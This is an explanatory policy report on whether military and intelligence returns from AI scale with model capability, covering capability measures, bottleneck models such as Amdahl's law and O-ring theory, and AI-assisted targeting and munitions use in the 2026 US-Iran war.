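# Do the national security returns from AI grow in proportion to model capability?

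## What would it mean for security returns to rise in line with AI capability?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments spend money on such models because they expect to gain military and intelligence power, and to gain more from better models. Capability here means what a model can do, as measured by tests. The security return is the gain in military or intelligence value that follows from a gain in capability. When a model doubles its score on a test, the armed force that uses it might become twice as effective, barely more effective, or able to do something it could not do before.

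The question is open because nobody has published a series of measurements that compares military results across successive models. Testers can run each new model on the same tasks, but armed forces fight rarely, against different opponents, and change their weapons and tactics along with their software. A war in which one side relied on AI therefore gives only one data point, which is hard to interpret. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also point out that companies keep secret how they build the models, while armed forces classify how they use them. Theory is not much further along. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) links AI to national power, but its model is qualitative and preliminary, with a quantitative version still to come. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior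 American security figures, found very few measurements even of AI's effect on science, and no sound way to project it. One interviewee, the retired general Jack Shanahan, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

### Measures of capability

The crudest measure of capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a company statement that Anthropic's frontier models mostly took no more than 10^26 operations. But compute is an input, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, estimates the gain from better methods at roughly threefold a year.

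A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, usually out of 100. Frontier models now score above 88% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) treats the test as no longer useful. Any benchmark with a maximum score eventually stops measuring further gains, and testers move to harder questions.

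Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one scale to get round the ceiling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. But a single number can hide differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. A codebreaking agency and a team that writes intrusion software could reasonably disagree about which model was better.

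Task length is the most widely cited measure of AI capability in public debate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to finish half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had almost no tasks left that were hard enough for the model to fail. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported the results in November, warned that measurement is becoming more difficult as the models improve. In one of the new tasks,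 models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

It is hard to measure what an equal step in capability adds, because equal steps are hard to identify. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete measured in human working time, therefore rises from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human timings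 shifts a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changes the doubling time.

Test scores can also overstate how well a model does real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times the internal ones. Those multiples are rough because Naam had to convert one scale to another and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But an error several times smaller would still matter to a general who uses a test score to predict what the model will do for a headquarters.

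### Measures of security value

Value is even harder to define, because the word covers at least three levels. Output is what a staff or a machine produces, such as targets processed or intercepts translated. Operational effect is what happens to the enemy, such as forces destroyed or secrets obtained. Strategic outcome is whether a state met its war aims or deterred an attack.

A staff that processes twice as many targets a day has doubled its output. The number of launchers it destroys also depends on aircraft, munitions and how quickly the launchers move, and the enemy's decision to give up depends on politics that no model affects. So the same software could, in the same campaign, produce returns that are linear in output, diminishing in operational effect and flat in outcome. Output is the easiest of these to count, and armed forces like to publish it, but it is the furthest from what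 governments are paying for.

Khlaaf and West similarly argue that new military technology, from the "electronic battlefields" of Vietnam to drone warfare in the Middle East, has never replaced a realistic assessment of what force can achieve. They also deny that general benchmarks establish fitness for a military task. Aviation regulators, they point out, certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Their argument concerns safety and fitness for purpose, and it doesn't prove that security returns are low, but it does mean that nobody can infer those returns from a benchmark score.

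### Five shapes

Imagine a chart with capability along the bottom and security value up the side. The five examples that follow are invented.

Returns are linear when each equal step in capability adds the same amount of value. For example, an intelligence agency that uses a model to transcribe radio traffic would see linear returns if every ten-point gain in accuracy freed ten linguists for other work.

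Security returns diminish when each further step in capability adds less than the one before. For example, a navy might use AI models to search satellite images for an enemy's twenty warships. The first model finds twelve, the next sixteen, and the one after that eighteen. No model can find the last two by analyzing images, because they are hidden under concrete.

Returns are increasing when each equal step in capability adds more than the last. Suppose an autonomous sabotage mission has ten stages and fails if any stage fails. If each stage is 70% reliable, the mission succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% it succeeds about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 100% always. Each step adds ten points of reliability, but the mission's success rate rises by roughly 8, then 24, then 65 points.

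A single jump in returns occurs at a threshold, a level of capability at which something previously impossible becomes possible. For example, three successive models might make progress on an enemy cipher without decrypting any messages, before a fourth breaks it and decrypts them all.

An S-shaped curve starts flat, steepens and then flattens again. For example, a model might coordinate drones attacking a well-defended ship. If it can manage only a few drones at once, the ship shoots them all down. Past some number, each improvement in the model gets more drones through. Once it can get enough through to sink the ship, further improvement adds nothing.

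The lower half of an S-shaped curve looks like increasing returns, the upper half looks like diminishing returns, and the middle, if steep enough, looks like a jump. Data from two or three generations of models, about as much as any war so far could provide, is not enough to distinguish an S-curve from these other shapes.

Security returns can also fall as capability grows. The think tank CNAS (2026) observes that greater capability can make results worse when a system has learned the wrong objective. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets gets better at hitting them.

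### Why "linear" depends on the units

Suppose security value rises by one unit each time a developer multiplies training compute by ten. Going from 10^24 operations to 10^25 adds one unit, and so does going from 10^25 to 10^26. These returns can correctly be called linear when measured against the *logarithm* of compute, which counts tenfold steps. They can also correctly be called steeply diminishing when measured against compute itself, because the second unit takes ten times as many extra operations as the first. If V = log₁₀ C, the value of one more operation is proportional to 1/C.

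How large the returns look depends on whether they are measured in successes or failures. In an old projection by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. Actual pass rates soon exceeded these figures because users found cleverer ways to apply the models, but the arithmetic is still instructive. Going from a billion dollars to a trillion adds only ten points to the pass rate, but it halves the failure rate, from 20% to 10%. A force that loses an aircraft with each failure might value that more than the cheaper early gains.

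Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give the general version. They distinguish bounded measures, which have a ceiling, from unbounded ones, and show that a small change of definition can turn one into the other. Take a task of n steps, each of which fails independently with a small probability ε. The whole task succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Fix the success rate you will accept at q, solve for n, and the longest task the model can manage is

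n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε,

with natural logarithms. At q = 50% and an error rate of 1% per step, n is about 69 steps. Cut the error rate to 0.5% and n is about 138. An officer who checks the model's work after every step sees accuracy creep from 99% to 99.5% and wonders what the money was for. Another, who hands over whole operations, sees the model take on jobs twice as long. They are using the same model.

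The compute needed for that improvement depends on the scaling law, the fitted relation between compute and error. Under the scaling law Fogelson and colleagues use for illustration, halving the error, and so doubling task length, takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Task length therefore rises steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but the gain per operation diminishes sharply. Performance also depends on inference compute, the compute spent running a model, since a model that fails a problem after brief reasoning may solve it if allowed to reason longer. Anyone making a claim about the shape of returns therefore has to specify the units on both axes, and ideally how long the model was allowed to reason.

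### Absolute and relative returns

The measure so far has been the absolute return, which is what a better model adds for the state that uses it. The relative return is what a lead over a rival adds, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one air force's software identifies 90% of enemy radars and its rival's identifies 60%, and some years later the figures are 99% and 95%. The leader's software has improved, but its lead has shrunk from 30 percentage points to four.

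Fogelson and colleagues prove that such a gap eventually closes on any bounded measure, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially, as long as the follower keeps gaining from shared progress in chips and methods. On many unbounded measures, including task length, the gap persists or widens. They add that some rewards are positional, meaning they go to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. This matters more in war than in most trades. If two interceptors meet and the faster decision wins, a lead of a few milliseconds could be worth as much as a lead of a minute.

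A narrower gap also doesn't guarantee a safer world. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of whether developers should release their models openly, separates the gap between privileged and poorer actors from everyone's total capability, and notes that the gap can shrink while total risk grows. A lead in models alone could also expire before an army had made any use of it. The Modern War Institute estimates that models anyone can download trail the frontier by three months, while armed forces, according to The Cipher Brief, need years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield.

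### Three views in dispute

Pruet and colleagues sort expectations into two extreme cases and one between them. In the gradual case, capability improves gently as resources grow, and the security effects arrive slowly enough for rivals to observe and respond. Pruet and colleagues associate this view with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 argument that AI is a "normal technology".

In the abrupt case, a modest increase in resources carries a model over a threshold and turns a small lead into a large one. Those who hold this view often expect a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals cannot resist the state that holds it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces this idea through the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others, including the claim that beyond some point the leader could hold its advantage indefinitely.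 Pruet and colleagues offer a more modest mechanism for a jump. Some military traps look attractive at first and turn bad only after a certain number of moves, so seeing one move further can let a planner avoid them and set them for others. Pruet and colleagues care whether gains come gradually or abruptly chiefly because it changes a weaker state's reasons to strike first.

The case between these two is what they call "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary capability in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary capability elsewhere. If that view is right, whether security returns grow in proportion to capability depends on the task. The same model could suddenly make a state better at breaking into networks but barely help it hold a trench.

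## How does a better model become a more effective force?

A model has no military effect until engineers connect it to data and weapons and a unit learns to use the resulting system. The unit then has to carry out an operation, and the operation has to change what an enemy government does. Any of these steps can reduce the benefit of a more capable model, and some can increase it.

The early links are easiest to see in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which adopted the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help a staff find and assign targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps's first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, a staff of 20 was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Better algorithms presumably account for only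 part of that reduction. The corps also had its operators work alongside the programmers, and the system could send fire orders directly to the artillery's computers, so nobody had to retype them.

Faster planning can help a force without doing much to change the outcome of a war. Slow air planning repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even when the process worked perfectly, aircraft struck a target three or four days after headquarters had set its priorities. Faster planning would have helped him, but his forces took Baghdad within three weeks anyway. The political result of the war depended heavily on the insurgency that followed, which faster planning would have done little to prevent.

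### The limit on a faster process

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning covers any process in which some steps get faster and others don't. Let the whole process take one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time spent on the steps that AI accelerates, and s the number of times faster those steps become. The accelerated steps now take p/s and the rest still take 1 − p, so

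speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that analysing intelligence takes 40% of the time in a strike cycle. Doubling the speed of analysis makes the whole cycle 1.25 times as fast. Making analysis ten times as fast raises that to 1.56, and making it instant raises it to only 1.67, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Applying the tenfold speedup to more of the cycle helps more than making analysis even faster. If it covered 60% of the cycle instead of 40%, the whole cycle would be 2.2 times as fast.

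American air planning offers an example of what p might be in practice. The joint air tasking cycle, the process for planning each day's air strikes, takes 72 hours. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's account, commanders' guidance takes the first 12 hours. Staff then spend 48 hours choosing targets, matching them to weapons and aircraft, and writing orders. Another 12 hours pass before the flying starts. The cycle would take 48 hours if AI halved the middle stage, about 29 if AI made it ten times faster, and 24 if AI made it instant.

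Those figures are generous, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons for targets. They are more confident about allocation, which means deciding which aircraft fly which missions and when, because delivery companies already solve similar problems with algorithms. AI might cut allocation time from 12 to 18 hours down to a few. Cutting it from 15 hours to 3 would shorten the whole cycle from 72 hours to 60, making it 1.2 times as fast.

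Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but how much a force gets done in a day depends on its slowest step. If a staff can prepare 50 targets a day for an air force that can strike 80, a model that lets the staff prepare 80 raises the number of strikes by 60%, but one that lets it prepare 500 raises it no further. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a similar limit in the artillery, where units that fire faster will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. AI could help by tracking stocks and planning deliveries, although much of the necessary data is in individual units' spreadsheets, and deliveries would still be limited by how many shells factories had made.

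Even a modest program can be worth a great deal if it speeds up the slowest step. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used a decision aid from the 1980s, primitive by today's standards, to route supplies and personnel. In *Comment on Scharre*, the economist Gross relays a claim that the savings equalled everything DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI over the previous 30 years.

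### Steps that all have to succeed

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat but whose few mistakes can spoil the band's performance. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure led the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986.

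Suppose a strike has five steps: detecting a target, identifying it, choosing a weapon, reaching the target and hitting it. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the strike succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A model that raises identification alone to 99% lifts the strike's success to 65%. Perfect identification would lift it only to 66%, so further work on that step adds less than one percentage point. Raising all five steps to 99% lifts success to 95%, a gain of 36 points. This is about six times the gain from improving identification alone, because improving a step adds more when the others are reliable. Returns therefore diminish when a force keeps improving one step, but increase when it improves all of them together.

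Automating some steps can also improve the steps people still do. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who hands one task to a machine and uses the saved time to do the remaining tasks better. For example, an analyst who no longer has to transcribe radio traffic can check each identification twice.

Kremer's theory concerns quality. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to quantity, asking how much an economy's output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, the "weak links", hold back the total. If the perfected tasks account for a share c of all costs, output rises by a factor of

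(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's limit with share of cost replacing share of time. Perfecting a third of the economy then raises output by 50%. At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, it raises output by less than 20%, and at σ = 3/4 it more than triples output.

Any value of σ for an armed force is a guess, and σ probably varies with the mission. A staff that knows which building to hit needs fewer bombs, so good intelligence can make up for a shortage of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of fuel.

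Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This figure is uncertain because they identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. Even at 57%, most of the growth would have come from using machines for new tasks. If armed forces are similar, a defence ministry would gain more by bringing AI into another part of the force than by upgrading the model where it already has one.

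The returns could still be enormous in the end. In the same model, perfecting 95% of tasks multiplies output only about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3, but growth becomes explosive if machines take over the last 5% as well. Someone who expects AI to transform military power can therefore accept the argument about weak links and still believe that AI and robots will eventually do every step. The disagreement is then about how soon machines will take over the last human steps, and whether they will take over all of them.

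Weak links also favour attackers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. An army that can't advance for lack of fuel might still use a good model to find the one rail junction its enemy can't do without.

### When steady progress looks sudden

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. At 90% reliability per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time. Each improvement cuts the error rate per step by a factor of ten, which looks like steady progress to the developer, but for an officer the first improvement turns a useless tool into an unreliable one and the second makes it worth relying on.

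The way people organise work around a model can also make the returns from better models jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI carry out several neighbouring steps in a row while a person checks only the final output. A slightly better model may change almost nothing at first, because the firm still needs a person partway through the chain. Once the model is reliable enough to run the whole chain, the cheapest way of organising the work changes abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms can adopt automation for several tasks at once even when its quality improves smoothly.

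The order of the steps matters. Demirer and colleagues found that AI does a smaller share of the work in American occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered through the day than in those where they are grouped together. They used a GPT model to order each occupation's steps. In air planning, allocation comes right before the writing of orders, so one system might do both before anyone checks. The choice of weapons comes between target selection and allocation, and as long as it needs an experienced human, one system can't go from target selection to allocation without stopping.

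The 100-step calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent and that nobody can repair a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how models perform when only the length of a task increases. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model that answered without reasoning first had the total right less than half the time. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not show that effect, and one of these, GPT-5, could execute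 more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. If so, a model that finishes ten-hour tasks half the time can reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. That would severely limit military use, where a single failure can be fatal. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure per minute probably falls as a task goes on.

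Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that ordinary test results can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, leaving mostly attempts at easy tasks still running. The risk then appears to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and found that accuracy fell on the same opening steps. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to be the largest cause. A long operation may therefore fail more often than separate tests of its steps would predict.

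Retrying failed steps reduces the need for a better model. If a unit can spot a failed step and repeat it once, a step that works 90% of the time becomes one that works 99% of the time. The five-step strike would then succeed about 95% of the time with the same model. Retrying is easy for a database search but much harder after a missile has missed or an intrusion has alerted the enemy.

### Why many thresholds can make a smooth curve

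An armed force performs thousands of tasks, and they need not all become possible at once. If task i is worth vᵢ and becomes possible at capability Tᵢ, the total value at capability C is

V(C) = the sum of vᵢ over all tasks with Tᵢ ≤ C.

If 100 equally valuable tasks have capability thresholds spread evenly over ten generations of models, each generation makes ten more tasks possible. Total value rises in small, equal steps, even though each task goes from impossible to possible in a single generation. If 60 of the thresholds instead fall between the fifth and sixth generations, total value jumps with the sixth.

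Something like the even spread seems to happen inside models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, at a different scale, but their average error fell smoothly. Results were more mixed in real language models, where some individual predictions improved at one particular model size but most improved at several.

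The best evidence from real work also favours gradual change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. Success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Tasks ten times longer had a success rate only about seven percentage points lower. If progress came in "crashing waves", models would jump from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length.

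These findings probably apply to much of a headquarters' paperwork, but they apply less well to a raid. The graders judged single pieces of work on tasks the researchers had already screened for suitability to AI, and no opponent was trying to spoil the result. On METR's software tasks, success falls much more steeply as tasks get longer, which is closer to the crashing-wave pattern.

Thresholds cluster when many tasks depend on the same thing. If an air force requires a certain reliability before AI can act unsupervised, one new model could meet that standard for dozens of jobs at once. Tasks that depend on the same data connection or skill, such as recognising camouflaged vehicles, could also cross their thresholds together. A single task can also make the total value jump if it is worth as much as reading an enemy's ciphers.

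### Gains that do not come from the model

A force can become more effective while its model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements from extra inference compute, better tools around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data or military hardware.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of inference compute by having seven models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget brought a roughly equal gain, so each additional token helped less. Better models also did more with the same budget. On a 32-step attack with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

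On a set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that newer models kept improving as their compute budgets grew, while older models gained less. Compute and model quality are therefore complements, like the steps of Kremer's production line, and each is worth more to a state that has the other. They are also partly substitutes. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much compute at run time to perform as well. It also reports that performance eventually levels off as run-time compute increases, whereas AISI saw no plateau in its network attack tests. Both findings could be right if newer models level off only at budgets larger than those AISI tried.

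Tools matter because a model on its own can only produce output for someone else to act on. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple tools add less as models improve, because a better model needs less help. Complex systems, in which a model uses many tools over many rounds, can add more. But the advantage may not last, because developers build successful additions into the next model, as Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) describe in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*. For example, users once had to prompt models to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to do so by itself.

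Restricted assets are harder for a rival to copy. A government may hold intercepted messages, details of undisclosed software flaws or decades of weapons-test results that no AI company has seen. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, though secrecy makes the military equivalent hard to estimate. The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to deploy their models on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Two months earlier, the news site The Decoder had reported a plan to also let companies train models on classified data, which the models could until then only read. Two states that run the same model could therefore get very different results.

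## What did faster AI targeting achieve in the war with Iran?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American planners used AI more heavily than in any earlier campaign. Officials have since released figures on how fast the software worked and how many targets American forces struck. Nine months of intermittent fighting also provide some evidence of what the strikes achieved.

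### What the Maven Smart System does

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the software that the XVIII Airborne Corps tried out from 2020. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an operator uses it. The system displays intelligence from many sources on one map (179 sources in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East). Computer-vision models trained to recognise particular kinds of object put a yellow box around each possible target in a satellite image or drone feed. The operator chooses a target and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, compared by distance, fuel and time. From the same screen, the operator can order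 the strike and watch the result.

Staff used to move each detection manually through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathered the data instantly, such an analyst could be up to 33 times as productive. Much of Maven's benefit may therefore come from connecting databases, which doesn't require a frontier model.

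The language model, Anthropic's Claude, came later. According to CSIS, language models in Maven answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help develop courses of action. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting.

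### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The best-known figures for Maven's speed appear in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Steckler attributes them to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models. The official said that staff had processed fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision and 1,000 a day with it, and that they could process 5,000 a day once Claude had streamlined their work.

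Computer vision multiplied the number of targets per day by at least ten, adding about 900, and Claude then multiplied it by five, adding 4,000. The returns look diminishing in ratios but increasing in absolute numbers. Neither comparison provides much evidence about returns to capability, because a vision model and a language model do different jobs and nobody has measured the difference in capability between them.

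All the figures come from one official, who spoke anonymously to the journalist Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven*. Later writers describe what the official counted in different ways. Steckler refers to targeting processes per day, and CSIS to a tenfold and then a fivefold increase in "targeting speed". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the program accelerated targeting to 5,000 in a single day. None of them explains whether a processed target is an object the software has flagged, a site an analyst has confirmed, or a complete plan with a weapon assigned, and none gives the number of staff or their error rate. The official was clearly describing how fast a staff could work, so 5,000 is not a number of strikes.

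American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, as Brennan, an Air Force officer, notes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day, or about 325 a day after the first day.

On the official's figures, computer vision alone could prepare about three times as many targets as American forces struck on an average day, and adding Claude raised that to about 15 times as many. This comparison would understate Claude's contribution if staff have to examine several candidates for every one they strike, or check the damage afterwards and start again. At five candidates per strike, 340 strikes would require 1,700 processed targets a day, which is more than computer vision alone could supply. Even then, two-thirds of the 5,000 targets that could be processed each day with Claude would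 not be needed.

The early strikes are also weaker evidence that Maven sped up targeting than they look. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at only somewhat more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, the United States was already striking several hundred targets a day in 2003, with a much larger targeting staff and no Maven. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the high totals in Iran don't have to be the result of AI.

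Claude may not be the only language model that contributed. The Pentagon has stated that Elon Musk's model Grok helped to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government made this claim in a federal lawsuit while defending Musk's data centre. The claim therefore also needs some discounting, because the government had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

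### Where the limit moved

If staff could prepare thousands of targets a day and forces struck only a few hundred, target preparation was not what limited the number of strikes. Part of the fall in strikes after the first day was probably unrelated to software. An opening attack can use targets that analysts have studied for months and missiles already loaded on ships. After that, crews have to rest, and aircraft have to refuel and rearm.

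Human approval could also have become a limit, although no public figures show how long commanders took. If 100 officers each spent 12 hours a day reviewing targets, each target would get 72 minutes of one officer's attention at 1,000 targets a day, and about 14 minutes at 5,000. A force that wanted to keep the 72-minute review would have to hire five times as many reviewers or leave most of the new capacity unused.

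There is better evidence that the United States ran short of targets worth striking. In July it bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then recommended stopping because the campaign had reached the limit of its effectiveness and had hit most of its designated targets. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) attributes this to an Axios report based on two sources. Cooper said one option was to return to major combat and attack the remaining 20% of targets on the list for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the original campaign.

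If the 13,000 targets struck by April were 80% of the target list, the list held about 16,000. A staff that processed 5,000 a day could get through it in little more than three days. This estimate is rough, because some of the 13,000 may have been repeat strikes, but it suggests why an even faster system would have added little. Targets also differ in value. The 13,000 included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders normally strike the most important targets first, so each additional thousand tends to be worth less than the one before, whether people or AI find them.

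The supply of munitions also limited what faster targeting could achieve. The US Navy had bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year for a decade, then fired more than 1,000 at Iran, nearly 12 years' worth of purchases. *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026) takes those figures from a November report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. But even if every Tomahawk hit a different target, 1,000 of them would account for only about 8% of the 13,000 targets, so most strikes must have used other weapons.

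The total cost was still very large. *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026) reports the GAO's finding that the United States used $24 billion of major munitions in seven weeks and may need up to four years to replace them. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed a shortfall and put spending on munitions at $22.3 billion up to the end of June, presumably because he counted differently.

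Exact munitions stocks are secret, so the figures below are estimates from the think tank CSIS. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates the share used by July, and *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates how long it would take, starting from May, to return to prewar levels.

| Weapon | Purpose | Share of prewar stock used | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Shooting down missiles and aircraft | About half | Three years or more |
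| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles at high altitude | About half | Three years or more |
| Tomahawk | Long-range strikes on land | About a third | Three years or more |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Naval air and missile defence | About a third | About two years |
| JASSM | Long-range strikes from aircraft | About a third | Several months to a year |
| PrSM | Long-range strikes from the ground | About half | Several months to a year |

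Army Times (2026) reports a different estimate from CSIS. In late July, CSIS estimated that 65% of Patriot interceptors had been used, leaving fewer than 1,000, and that 38% of THAAD interceptors had been used.

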